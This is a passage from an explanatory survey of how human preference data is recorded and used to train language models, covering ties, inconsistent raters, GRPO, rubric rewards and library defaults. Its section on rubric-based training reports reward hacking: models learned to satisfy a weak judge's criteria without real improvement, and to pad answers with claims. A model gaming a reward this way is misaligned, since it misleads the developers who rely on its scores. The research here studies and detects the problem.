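| Maze | RENEW | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | Uniform | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding tiles | RENEW | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Uniform | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | RENEW | 0.078 | 0.085 |

Including ties helped in three cases, hurt in two and made no difference in one. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues continued to leave ties out. Their program never made a mistake, so the experiment tests whether accurate tie labels help, and they added little. But the experiment only compared including ties with dropping them. Human raters without a tie button usually have to pick a winner, which adds noise that this experiment didn't include. The theory predicts that including ties helps most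 when raters would otherwise have to pick a winner.

### Answers without opinions

People often give an answer when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many survey respondents, asked the same political question at different times, answered almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that preference data contain many non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine raters' judgments.

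They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot, from errors in the measurement (such as a rater who misread the task) and from genuine preferences. To tell these apart, they propose four checks:

- Does the rater give the same answer to the same item later?
- Does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Does it survive a change in the order of the responses?
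- Do the rater's answers to related items fit together?

They applied the first two to existing datasets in which people gave ratings out of 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone had rated the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave no plausible basis for a strong view. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and could reasonably have seen it as balanced one time and evasive another. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common they are among all ratings.

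In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings of a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

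The most striking claim, which deserves some caution, is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The more detailed results come from a simulation that drew five raters at a time for each prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts evidently flip whichever half is removed, so removing noise can't explain all of the 18.6%.

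The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. For each topic, such as self-harm, it divides the variance of a rater's scores by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. But requests about one topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can get a high ratio, while one who gives every request the same score gets zero. The "consistent" half also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering may have removed more lenient raters, not just careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

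Ratings out of 100 are probably less stable than choices between two responses, so these figures may overstate the problem for preference pairs. The repeat test is easy to run on pairs, though. If a share q of someone's choices are coin flips and the rest never change, the person will agree with an earlier choice 1 − q/2 of the time. Agreement of 80% would then mean that 40% of the choices were random. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. (No repeat test can catch a rater who consistently misunderstands the question, for instance by reading "helpful" as "informative".)

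They also recommend giving raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. If many people choose it for the same prompt, the prompt or the instructions may be unclear. If one person uses it constantly, that person may be assigned to the wrong field or may be using it to avoid reading. A developer can investigate either pattern, but can't distinguish a random guess from a real preference once it is recorded as one.

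### Options that can't be ranked

A rater may fully understand both responses and still find that neither is better. Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have argued that such options need not be equal. The main argument uses the small improvement described in the first section. If A is the accurate but brusque reply to the grieving user and B is the kind but vague one, fixing a typo in A produces a better reply, A+. But a rater who couldn't choose between A and B will usually find it no easier to choose between A+ and B, so A and B can't have been equal.

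One objection is that the rater doesn't know which reply is better. That explanation works well when a rater compares two proofs in an unfamiliar field, where an expert could say which is better. It's less convincing here, because it is hard to think of a fact about the two replies that the rater is missing. Another objection is that "better" is vague, like "tall", and this comparison is a borderline case. If so, the rater's hesitation is still appropriate, and a forced choice still records a more precise judgment than the rater made.

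Tie labels don't solve the problem. Suppose the file has a tie between A and B, a tie between A+ and B, and a win for A+ over A. No set of scores fits all three labels. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit puts A+ about 1.5 above A, with B halfway between, and predicts that 68% of raters will prefer A+ to B, even though the raters marked that pair as a tie.

The strongest reply is that having raters abstain doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because it still has to send the grieving user something. Even if neither response is better, the model must assign each a probability, and if the pair is left out of training, the reference model determines those probabilities.

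This is true, but having to act doesn't make one option better. Someone who can't rank two careers still has to choose one, and that choice doesn't show that the other was worse. The distinction matters in training because if a rater arbitrarily picks the accurate but brusque answer, the reward model may learn that accuracy outweighs kindness and apply that to thousands of other conversations.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare raters to judges, who also have to use discretion when principles conflict. In their example, a user reports feeling tired and having trouble concentrating. The assistant should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety, and the best reply depends on which of these takes priority. Like a rater, a court can't refuse to rule, but others can review and correct its decisions, and precedent develops gradually.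 Training, by contrast, can spread the effect of a rater's click across millions of conversations at once. On this view, a forced choice is acceptable if the record shows that it was forced. Buyl and colleagues found that raters in two safety datasets, including HH-RLHF, often used their discretion arbitrarily.

Separate scores for accuracy and kindness would preserve the conflict, but there is often an easier solution. A rater who can't choose between an accurate but brusque reply and a kind but vague one can usually describe a reply that is both accurate and kind. If someone writes that reply, the rater will prefer it to both originals, which gives two ordinary preference pairs.

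## Reward functions, rubrics and environments

A preference pair compares two existing responses. A newer kind of training file contains only prompts. The model writes its own responses during training, and a program, a reward model or another language model scores them. TRL's term for such a file is a prompt-only dataset. To convert preference data to this format, Hugging Face suggests deleting the chosen and rejected responses, which also deletes the human judgment. People's judgments can then influence training only through the scoring.

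### GRPO with four rollouts

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes the version in TRL. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and an extra column in the file holds the right answer, 408. The model writes four responses (rollouts), and a short program gives each a score of 1 if its final answer is 408 and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each score with the rest of the group:

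advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one response is right, the average is 0.25. The squared differences from that average add up to 0.75. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of rollouts) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Final answer | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
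| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The update raises the probability of every token in the first response and lowers it for every token in the others, in proportion to each response's advantage. If three responses had been right, each would have had an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one −1.5, so a response with the less common result always gets the largest update.

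If all the answers sampled for a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For a problem the model solves 10% of the time, this happens with 66% of groups of four answers, but only 19% of groups of 16.

By default, TRL's GRPO trainer leaves out RLHF's penalty for drifting from the reference model. Hugging Face describes this as common practice.

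### What a reward function can use

A custom reward function in TRL is an ordinary Python function that receives the prompts, the responses and every other column in the dataset, and returns a number for each response. The DPO trainer drops most extra columns, but a custom reward function can use a tie label, a list of criteria or Ben's remark about citing a source to decide the reward.

A rater's verdict that A is better than B applies only to those two responses, and the model is now writing new ones. A developer would have to train a reward model on such verdicts before they could be used to score the new responses. Reasons and criteria therefore become much more useful in this setup, because a criterion such as "it cites a source" can help score a response the rater never saw.

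A developer can also combine several reward functions, and TRL adds up their rewards, with optional weights. A function can return "None" for prompts it doesn't apply to, so one dataset can mix math and coding. Even Hugging Face's own example gets this wrong. Its dataset labels programming tasks "code", but the coding reward function looks for "coding", so neither the math function nor the coding function would score them.

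### Environments for agents

A reward function can also score a long interaction after it ends. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* distinguishes tools, where each call is independent, from environments, which keep track of what has happened. A developer builds an environment by writing a class with a "reset" method that starts a new episode. TRL turns the class's other public methods into tools. It creates a separate copy of the environment for each rollout, lets the model call tools and read the results until it stops, and then passes the finished environment to the reward function.

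In one example, the model plays Wordle, in which players have six attempts to guess a five-letter word. The only tool is "guess", and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved but couldn't win consistently, while a 20-billion-parameter model could.

A developer could put the Cambridge request from earlier into an environment too. The environment would secretly pick one of the two cities and offer a tool for asking the user a question. At the end it would give 1 point for a plan for the right city, minus 0.1 if the model had asked. Nobody would have to judge whether a question looks better than an itinerary. (Someone would still have to simulate the user realistically.)

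Hugging Face recommends simple rewards that check the final state rather than the path, because they gave cleaner training signals in Wordle and Sudoku. This is sensible for puzzles, but in a conversation the path also matters. A reward that checks only the final state would give the same score to an assistant that asks nine questions before planning the user's day and one that asks a single question, if both reach the same final state.

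Two other libraries divide the work differently.

| Library | What the developer writes | Where rewards can come from |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | An environment class, whose public methods become tools | A reward function that reads the environment after the episode |
| OpenRLHF | A "reset" and a "step" function | Each step |
| verl | A function that runs the whole interaction, or only the tools | The finished interaction, or individual tool calls |

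OpenRLHF's *Design Paradigm* describes a system in which any training algorithm works with single-turn or multi-turn rollouts. Single-turn rollouts are the default, and OpenRLHF estimates that they cover about 99% of use cases.

In verl, the developer's function returns the tokens of the interaction along with a mask that marks which ones the model wrote, so the model can use tool results as context without being trained to produce them. verl's *Agent Loop* explains that converting a finished conversation back into tokens doesn't always reproduce the ones the model generated, and that verl's developers found this could stop training from converging. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, updated in May 2026, describes a check that compares the boundaries between turns with the model's standard conversation format and by default stops the run if they differ.

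Environments solve the storage problem because a rollout can have any number of turns and tool calls. But they don't show which turn led to the reward, so a developer still needs one of the credit-assignment methods described earlier.

### How a rubric becomes a number

When no program can check an answer, a developer can write a rubric and have a language model check each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI labeled criteria by importance and gave each label a weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", a common mistake to avoid. The reward is

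reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the question about knuckles and arthritis, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that cracking knuckles doesn't cause arthritis | 1.0 |
| Cites a study | 0.7 |
| Stays under 100 words | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending unnecessary treatment | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 2.9. A short answer that cites a study but wrongly blames knuckle-cracking for arthritis misses only the first criterion and scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A correct answer that is too long and has no citation also scores 0.66. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it compensation when a response misses a critical criterion but recovers the reward by meeting easier ones.

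A hard requirement stops high scores on some criteria from making up for a failure on another. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to the scoring code in OpenEnv, describes a "gate" that returns zero when a score is below a threshold. In the main example, code that doesn't compile gets no reward. If it compiles, tests count for 70% of the reward and style for 30%. A gate can also enforce a minimum safety rating, which no weighted average can do.

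OpenEnv can also use a language model as a judge, but the guide's example seems to contain a serious mistake. The judge gives a rating from 0 to 10, which is then clamped to between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this gives ratings of 2 and 9 the same score of 1.

### Do rubrics produce better models?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Besides adding up weights, they tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did best overall. Compared with asking for a rating without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same general criteria for every prompt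 did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no other help | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
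| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a rubric clearly raised the score, but giving it only a reference answer raised the score by almost eight points, nearly as much as a rubric written without a reference answer.

The HealthBench results probably overstate the benefit. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, as training did, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation. A model that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in training could therefore have raised its HealthBench score the same way. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way because its questions have fixed answers.

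Later work, also from Scale AI, shows that this worry is justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B checking answers against the criteria. A panel of three stronger models then checked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly satisfied according to the training checker were rejected by all three panel members.

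| Checker used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, most of the apparent new progress was false. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. With the stronger checker, the score was still improving when training ended.

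The checkers made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied what it required without stating it, or merely addressed the same general topic. With the knuckle rubric, for example, a checker might accept "research shows" as citing a study.

A better checker doesn't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that many criteria only require an answer to mention something, so the model learns to write longer answers with more claims. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so this is not direct evidence about what people prefer. But it suggests that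 training with a rubric can teach the kind of superficial habits that models learn from preference pairs, which the method was meant to avoid.

They also found a way to tell when to stop training that doesn't require a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

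### Who writes the rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually based on a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. Another model then decided whether each response met these criteria. A person's judgment may therefore enter the process only through the reference answer, and sometimes not at all.

The comparison tested whether the trained model satisfies physicians' criteria, and model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones. That result doesn't show that a model would write the same criteria as a patient would, or detect when a technically complete answer is frightening to read.

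*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback, a method that turns the comments people wrote in HelpSteer3 into yes-or-no judgments about single responses. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

A language model first reads each comment and extracts principles, such as "code readability: no". It must quote the passage that supports each principle, and the researchers discard any principle whose quotation doesn't closely match the comment. They also drop the 13.8% of principles that a response only partly fulfills, since "partly" could mean 10% or 90%. Finally, they keep a principle only if all three raters mentioned something similar.

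This last filter is by far the most severe, reducing about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or about 33,000 after combining the three raters' versions. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority view agreed with the extracted judgment 88.9% of the time. The remaining principles are therefore mostly faithful to the comments, but they cover only what every rater noticed, so Ben's reason is lost if he is the only one who cares about sources.

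The reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". The score is

score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a meaningful zero, where the model gives both answers equal probability. A developer can also change the principle without retraining.

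The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness, and on PrincipleBench, a new human-labeled test of qualities such as clarity and repetition.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on preferences about the same responses | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| RLBFF | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| RLBFF, always given "accuracy of information" as the principle | 81.9% | 70.9% | – |
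| RLBFF, reasoning before it answers | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

Wang and colleagues gave the reward model the best-fitting principle for each category of test question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, most of RLBFF's advantage on JudgeBench disappeared. Much of RLBFF's benefit therefore comes from giving the reward model the right principle. This is a real advantage over a Bradley-Terry model, which can't use a principle this way, but it requires someone to know which principle matters.

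They then used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Its Arena Hard v2 score rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. Some of this gain may come from the reasoning rather than the yes-or-no principles, since the Bradley-Terry model scored responses without reasoning first.

### Back to a single number

A rubric may contain twenty criteria, but GRPO needs one score per response. If three criteria have equal weight, a response that meets only the first and third gets the same reward as one that meets only the second and third, so GRPO gives both the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding up rewards before comparing responses discards information about the trade-offs between the rewards.

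Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose calculating a separate advantage for each criterion and then adding those up. The table applies both methods to four answers to the knuckle question. (GDPO also rescales its results across the whole batch, which the table leaves out.)

| Answer | Accurate | Cites a source | Short | Criteria met | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
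| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 1 | −0.87 | −1.13 |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | 1 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

GDPO scores the accurate answer higher than the one with a source only because accuracy was rarer in this group. If two of the four answers had been accurate, answers 1 and 2 would have tied again. The method does not take into account that accuracy matters more. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore describes GDPO as still a form of implicit weighting.

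GDPO did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' tests of tool use, math and coding. On AIME, a math competition, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 6.3% and kept more of its answers short. They found that changing the reward weights often failed to change a model's priorities, because the model kept optimizing for whichever reward was easiest. Giving the easy reward only after the model had earned the hard one worked better.

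If a developer has no preference between an accurate answer without a source and an inaccurate answer with one, the two should get the same reward. But most people do have a preference, and it is easy to choose equal weights without thinking about it.

GRPO can also lose the strength of a preference. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up the small difference. With only two rollouts, the advantages are always 0.71 and −0.71 unless the scores tie, so they reflect only which response scored higher.

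In the Cambridge environment, comparing one rollout that asks with one that answers immediately would again wrongly favor the immediate answer. Larger groups help. With two rollouts of each kind, asking has the higher advantage on average, because the advantages in a group with one right guess and one wrong guess still reflect how badly the wrong one scored.

TRL has a setting that turns off the division, which would keep the size of the differences. When Liu and colleagues tried this for tool use, though, the model learned to make correct calls but never reliably learned the required format.

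### Where developers still use pairs

Preference pairs often supply the reward for this newer kind of training. NVIDIA's NeMo RL lets developers train a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs and then use it as an environment that scores GRPO rollouts. Anything the pairs left out is still missing from the reward, even though the language model never trains on them directly.

Wang and colleagues note that developers of recent open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, use both human feedback and rewards that a program can verify. According to Hugging Face's summary, DeepSeek first trained its reasoning model R1 on some initial examples, then used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for math, coding and logic. It next trained the model to imitate 600,000 selected reasoning samples and 200,000 general ones. A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness,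 where people's preferences matter more and rules are harder to write.

Some developers still use pairs more directly, as in the DPO stage of Olmo 3 and the reward model for the voice model Step-Audio-R1.5. These examples don't establish how common pairs are among new open models, but they suggest that pairs remain useful when quality is hard to check with a program or rubric. A program can check a multiplication, and a rubric can check whether a medical answer includes a warning, but neither helps much in choosing between two poems.

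## How a default format becomes a norm

Developers may keep using preference pairs for poems and chat because pairs suit those tasks, or because the tools make pairs the easiest option. Someone with a file of pairs can start DPO in TRL with fewer than ten lines of code, while someone with full rankings or written reasons first has to write a loader and a loss function. A new field in a popular library could bring back information that raters already give if pairs persist mostly out of habit, but it would mostly stay empty if they persist because they are cheap to collect and work well.

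### How many people depend on TRL

TRL had 3 million downloads a month in March 2026, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which compares TRL with eight other post-training libraries.

| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars | Preference methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | DPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO and others |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | DPO |
| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 | None ready-made |
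| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | None |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | DPO, KTO and ORPO, with help from TRL |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | DPO |
| OAT | 218 | 600 | DPO, SimPO, IPO and XPO |
| PRIME-RL | – | 1,200 | None |
| PipelineRL | – | 400 | None |

TRL had about three and a half times as many downloads as the other six libraries with download figures combined. Downloads overstate its number of users, because every automated test or new cloud machine that installs TRL adds one. GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, put LLaMA-Factory far ahead and verl slightly ahead of TRL.

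All five libraries with preference methods offer DPO, but only TRL and LLaMA-Factory offer KTO. A developer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore has fewer libraries to choose from than one with preference pairs.

The table leaves out Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular training tools, because they run on top of TRL. Hugging Face recalls that renaming an argument or changing a default in TRL immediately caused problems for these projects. For example, if TRL's developers halved the DPO trainer's default limit of 1,024 tokens, a tool built on TRL that doesn't set its own limit could cut off the ends of more conversations, even though its users had changed nothing.

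TRL's settings reach many people, but download figures can't show whether those settings affect the judgments that researchers collect.

### Stable and experimental trainers

Version 1.0 of TRL divided its trainers into stable and experimental groups. The stable trainers follow semantic versioning, so an ordinary update shouldn't break existing code, while the experimental ones may change or disappear in any release without notice. In March, the stable group covered supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, RLOO and GRPO.

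KTO has since joined them, along with a trainer for distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's predictions. The table takes its trainers from Hugging Face's August 2026 list and groups them by the data they use.

| Data | Stable | Experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO, reward modeling | CPO, ORPO |
| One response with a label | KTO | BCO |
| Labeled steps | – | Process reward models |
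| Prompts only | GRPO, RLOO | Online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO |

The "experimental" label hinders a researcher only slightly, since using an experimental trainer takes a change to one line of code. A company that expects its training code to work next year has more reason for caution. It can rely on TRL to train on pairs, and now on single labels, but not on judgments about each step of an answer.

Hugging Face decides whether to promote a trainer to stable by weighing how much work it takes to maintain against how much people use it. Trainers for popular methods can qualify, and so can those that are easy to maintain. This is a sensible rule for a small team, but it favors methods that are already common. More people use methods that already have data, so the trainers for those methods become stable, which gives people another reason to produce data for them.

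The rule may also favor methods that resemble DPO. Before promoting KTO and several other candidates, the developers planned to make the candidates' code as similar as possible to that of existing trainers. KTO uses one response where DPO uses two, so the two trainers can share most of their structure. A trainer for whole conversations with a judgment on every turn would probably share less and need more users to justify the extra work.

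### The data in the examples

People learning a library usually begin by running its examples. TRL's quick starts for both DPO and reward modeling load "ultrafeedback_binarized", a version of UltraFeedback already reduced to pairs.

Hugging Face's *Preference datasets* lists six datasets that TRL's developers prepared in this format. In a copy from May 2025, the UltraFeedback dataset had about 6,500 downloads and the other five had about 1,300 combined. UltraFeedback's existing popularity explains some of that gap, but many of the downloads probably came from people running TRL's example, since anyone who only wanted the data could have taken it from the H4 team or Argilla.

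KTO's quick start uses a dataset called "kto-mix-14k". According to code from Oumi, an open platform for training models, this is a reformatted version of Argilla's "dpo-mix-7k". The names suggest that 7,000 pairs became 14,000 single responses, half labeled good and half bad. KTO is meant to let developers train without pairs, but its standard example is made from them. A newcomer who runs it learns the new format but sees only judgments that could have been stored as pairs.

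Column names also help people find a dataset. In *Librarian Bot*, an automated account on the Hub, Hugging Face's site for sharing models and data, proposes adding a "dpo" tag to a dataset based only on its columns being named "chosen", "rejected" and "prompt". The stated purpose of the tag is to make the dataset easier to find. A file of rankings has no such columns, so the bot would not propose the tag for it under this rule.

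Even a file of pairs can fail the test if its columns have the wrong names. Hugging Face shows how to prepare Code-Preference-Pairs, a set of programming examples whose better answers are in a column called "accepted". The script renames that column and one other, then drops two more. Renaming a column loses no information, but someone with a ranking of five answers has the same incentive to match the standard names, and can only do so by leaving out or splitting up part of the ranking.

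A default format also makes datasets easier to combine. Djuhera and colleagues built the UltraMix dataset by selecting the best examples from five collections, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. UltraMix was 30% smaller than the best of the five and produced better models. The collections were easy to mix because all five were available as pairs. If one had held rankings, another ratings from 0 to 4 and a third written comments, the researchers would first have had to decide how to convert comments into scores.

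They chose those five because they appear often in papers and on dataset sites. That makes their results useful to more people and also draws more attention to datasets already in pairs.

### Tests made of pairs

A format is harder to replace once researchers also use it to measure progress. *RewardBench* consists of pairs, so it tests the same judgment that models learn to predict in Bradley-Terry training. Evaluators also compare chatbots through pairwise votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey for statisticians that shares its title with the textbook, treats this kind of evaluation as another use of the same statistical framework.

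Such a test can miss the benefit of richer training data. In the Cambridge example, an immediate plan for the right city beats a question by 0.1, and a plan for the wrong city loses to it by 0.9. One reward model learns these gaps, while another learns a gap of 0.5 in both cases. Both rank the better conversation first every time, so both score 100%. But if the two cases are equally common, the first model scores asking 0.4 higher than answering on average, while the second scores them equally, so only the first would teach an assistant to ask.

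A developer who collected strength of preference and then measured pairwise accuracy might therefore see almost no gain and stop collecting it. This may be why Meta's margins seemed to help so little, although their true benefit may also have been small.

Some researchers go further and use the same conversion for both training and test data. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes training on binarized UltraFeedback and testing on 1,000 pairs preprocessed the same way. If the conversion rule tends to favor long answers over accurate ones, both sets share that tendency, and a model scores higher for learning it.

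Researchers may also reuse the format in new data to make a comparison fair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tested whether a model learns more from its own answers than from other models' answers. The model wrote two new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, though it could have written five or ten, and PairRM, a model that compares responses, picked the winner. PairRM also relabeled the old pairs so that both sets had the same judge. This was good experimental practice, since the researchers needed new pairs to compare with the old ones.

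Perhaps the most telling case is *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which aims to preserve differences among raters but still relies on pairwise choices. Its datasets had to contain pairs, or judgments that convert reliably into pairs, and each response needed at least two judges. For one dataset, the researchers left out ties and counted each remaining judgment as a vote for one response. They kept the share of votes on each side, which ordinary preference files discard. However, 100 ties would have disappeared from this data, even though they are a very different result from 50 votes each way.

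Some tests use more than two options. In the safety test that Movva and colleagues used, the reward model had to pick the right response from four. This checks a little more than a pair does, but it still doesn't record the reason for a preference or how strong it is.

### Did the libraries start it?

Researchers were using preference pairs years before DPO existed, so DPO and TRL's trainer for it probably didn't establish the format. Christiano and colleagues used pairs in 2017. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at Anthropic turned material from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia into pairs of a better and a worse text, even though StackExchange and Reddit posts have vote totals that could have served as ratings. OpenAI split its raters' rankings into pairs for InstructGPT. TRL dates from about 2020, but it can't have had a DPO trainer until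 2023.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF came out in 2022, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* identifies it as the first open collection of human preferences on general topics. PyTorch's *Preference datasets* calls for two columns, "chosen" and "rejected", and illustrates them with Anthropic's data. In this case, at least, the library modeled its format on the dataset.

Other developers arrived at the same paired format but named the fields differently. The class in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.dpo* reads a "chosen_response" and a "rejected_response", OpenAI uses preferred and non-preferred outputs, and Code-Preference-Pairs uses "accepted". If everyone had copied TRL, they would probably have copied its field names too. A common cause is more likely, and the obvious one is the loss. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) attributes the use of binary or ranked data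 to training methods that need it.

Researchers also had good reasons to choose comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a basic tradeoff between how much a form of feedback can express and how efficiently people can give it. In survey research, a 2000 study cited in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had already found that forcing people to rank options separated their preferences more clearly than rating scales did and produced fewer extreme scores.

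Developers can keep using a format for different reasons than the ones that led them to adopt it. They may have adopted preference pairs in 2017 because they were cheap, and may still use them in 2026 partly because the data loaders, examples and tests are all written for them.

### When the tools and the field disagree

TRL's history suggests that researchers will abandon a default when they have enough to gain. According to Hugging Face, reward models seemed essential for PPO, became optional when DPO appeared, and then returned as programs that check answers. Any design based on their original form would have been "obsolete twice over". By September 2026, even though TRL supported DPO well, 21 of the 45 projects in Hugging Face's *Examples* used GRPO or a close variant, and only three trained on stored preferences. These counts exaggerate the shift away from stored preferences, because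 the basic scripts for each trainer, including DPO, are kept elsewhere.

New methods can also reach the library quickly. SDPO, which learns from written feedback, dates from 2026, and TRL had an experimental version by the end of March. One of the three preference examples is for another experimental method, Triple Preference Optimization, and uses a dataset built for that method from UltraFeedback. The usual two-response format evidently didn't prevent anyone from adding the method.

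Putting something in a library also doesn't make people use it. TRL's developers once added a Judge abstraction, a common interface for different ways of evaluating model outputs. By their account, it was never really used because it didn't match how people worked. The margin column is a closer parallel. TRL once accepted it and OpenRLHF still does, yet most developers binarize their data without one. Since the field was available, the main obstacles must have been something else, perhaps the cost of asking raters how strong their preferences were or the small gains that Meta reported.

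These cases count against the strong claim that libraries determine what the field does, but they are weaker evidence against a modest version of it. The Judge abstraction was a convenience for programmers, and using it didn't make a dataset easier to find. The margin was optional, so a newcomer could run every example without learning that it existed. GRPO replaced human judgments with automatic checks in areas such as math, where the gains were large and the checks were easy to run. It therefore doesn't show how easily someone could introduce a richer record of human judgments, which requires raters, a new loss and a suitable test all at once.

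Some researchers have said directly that tools held them back, though more in collecting feedback than in training. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports that existing annotation tools suited only small projects and particular types of feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that libraries have made research in the area more approachable, which implies that work outside them is harder. The survey also mentions POLAR, a library that could learn from several types of feedback. POLAR ran in MATLAB and used Bayesian methods, so it was of little use to someone training a chatbot in Python.

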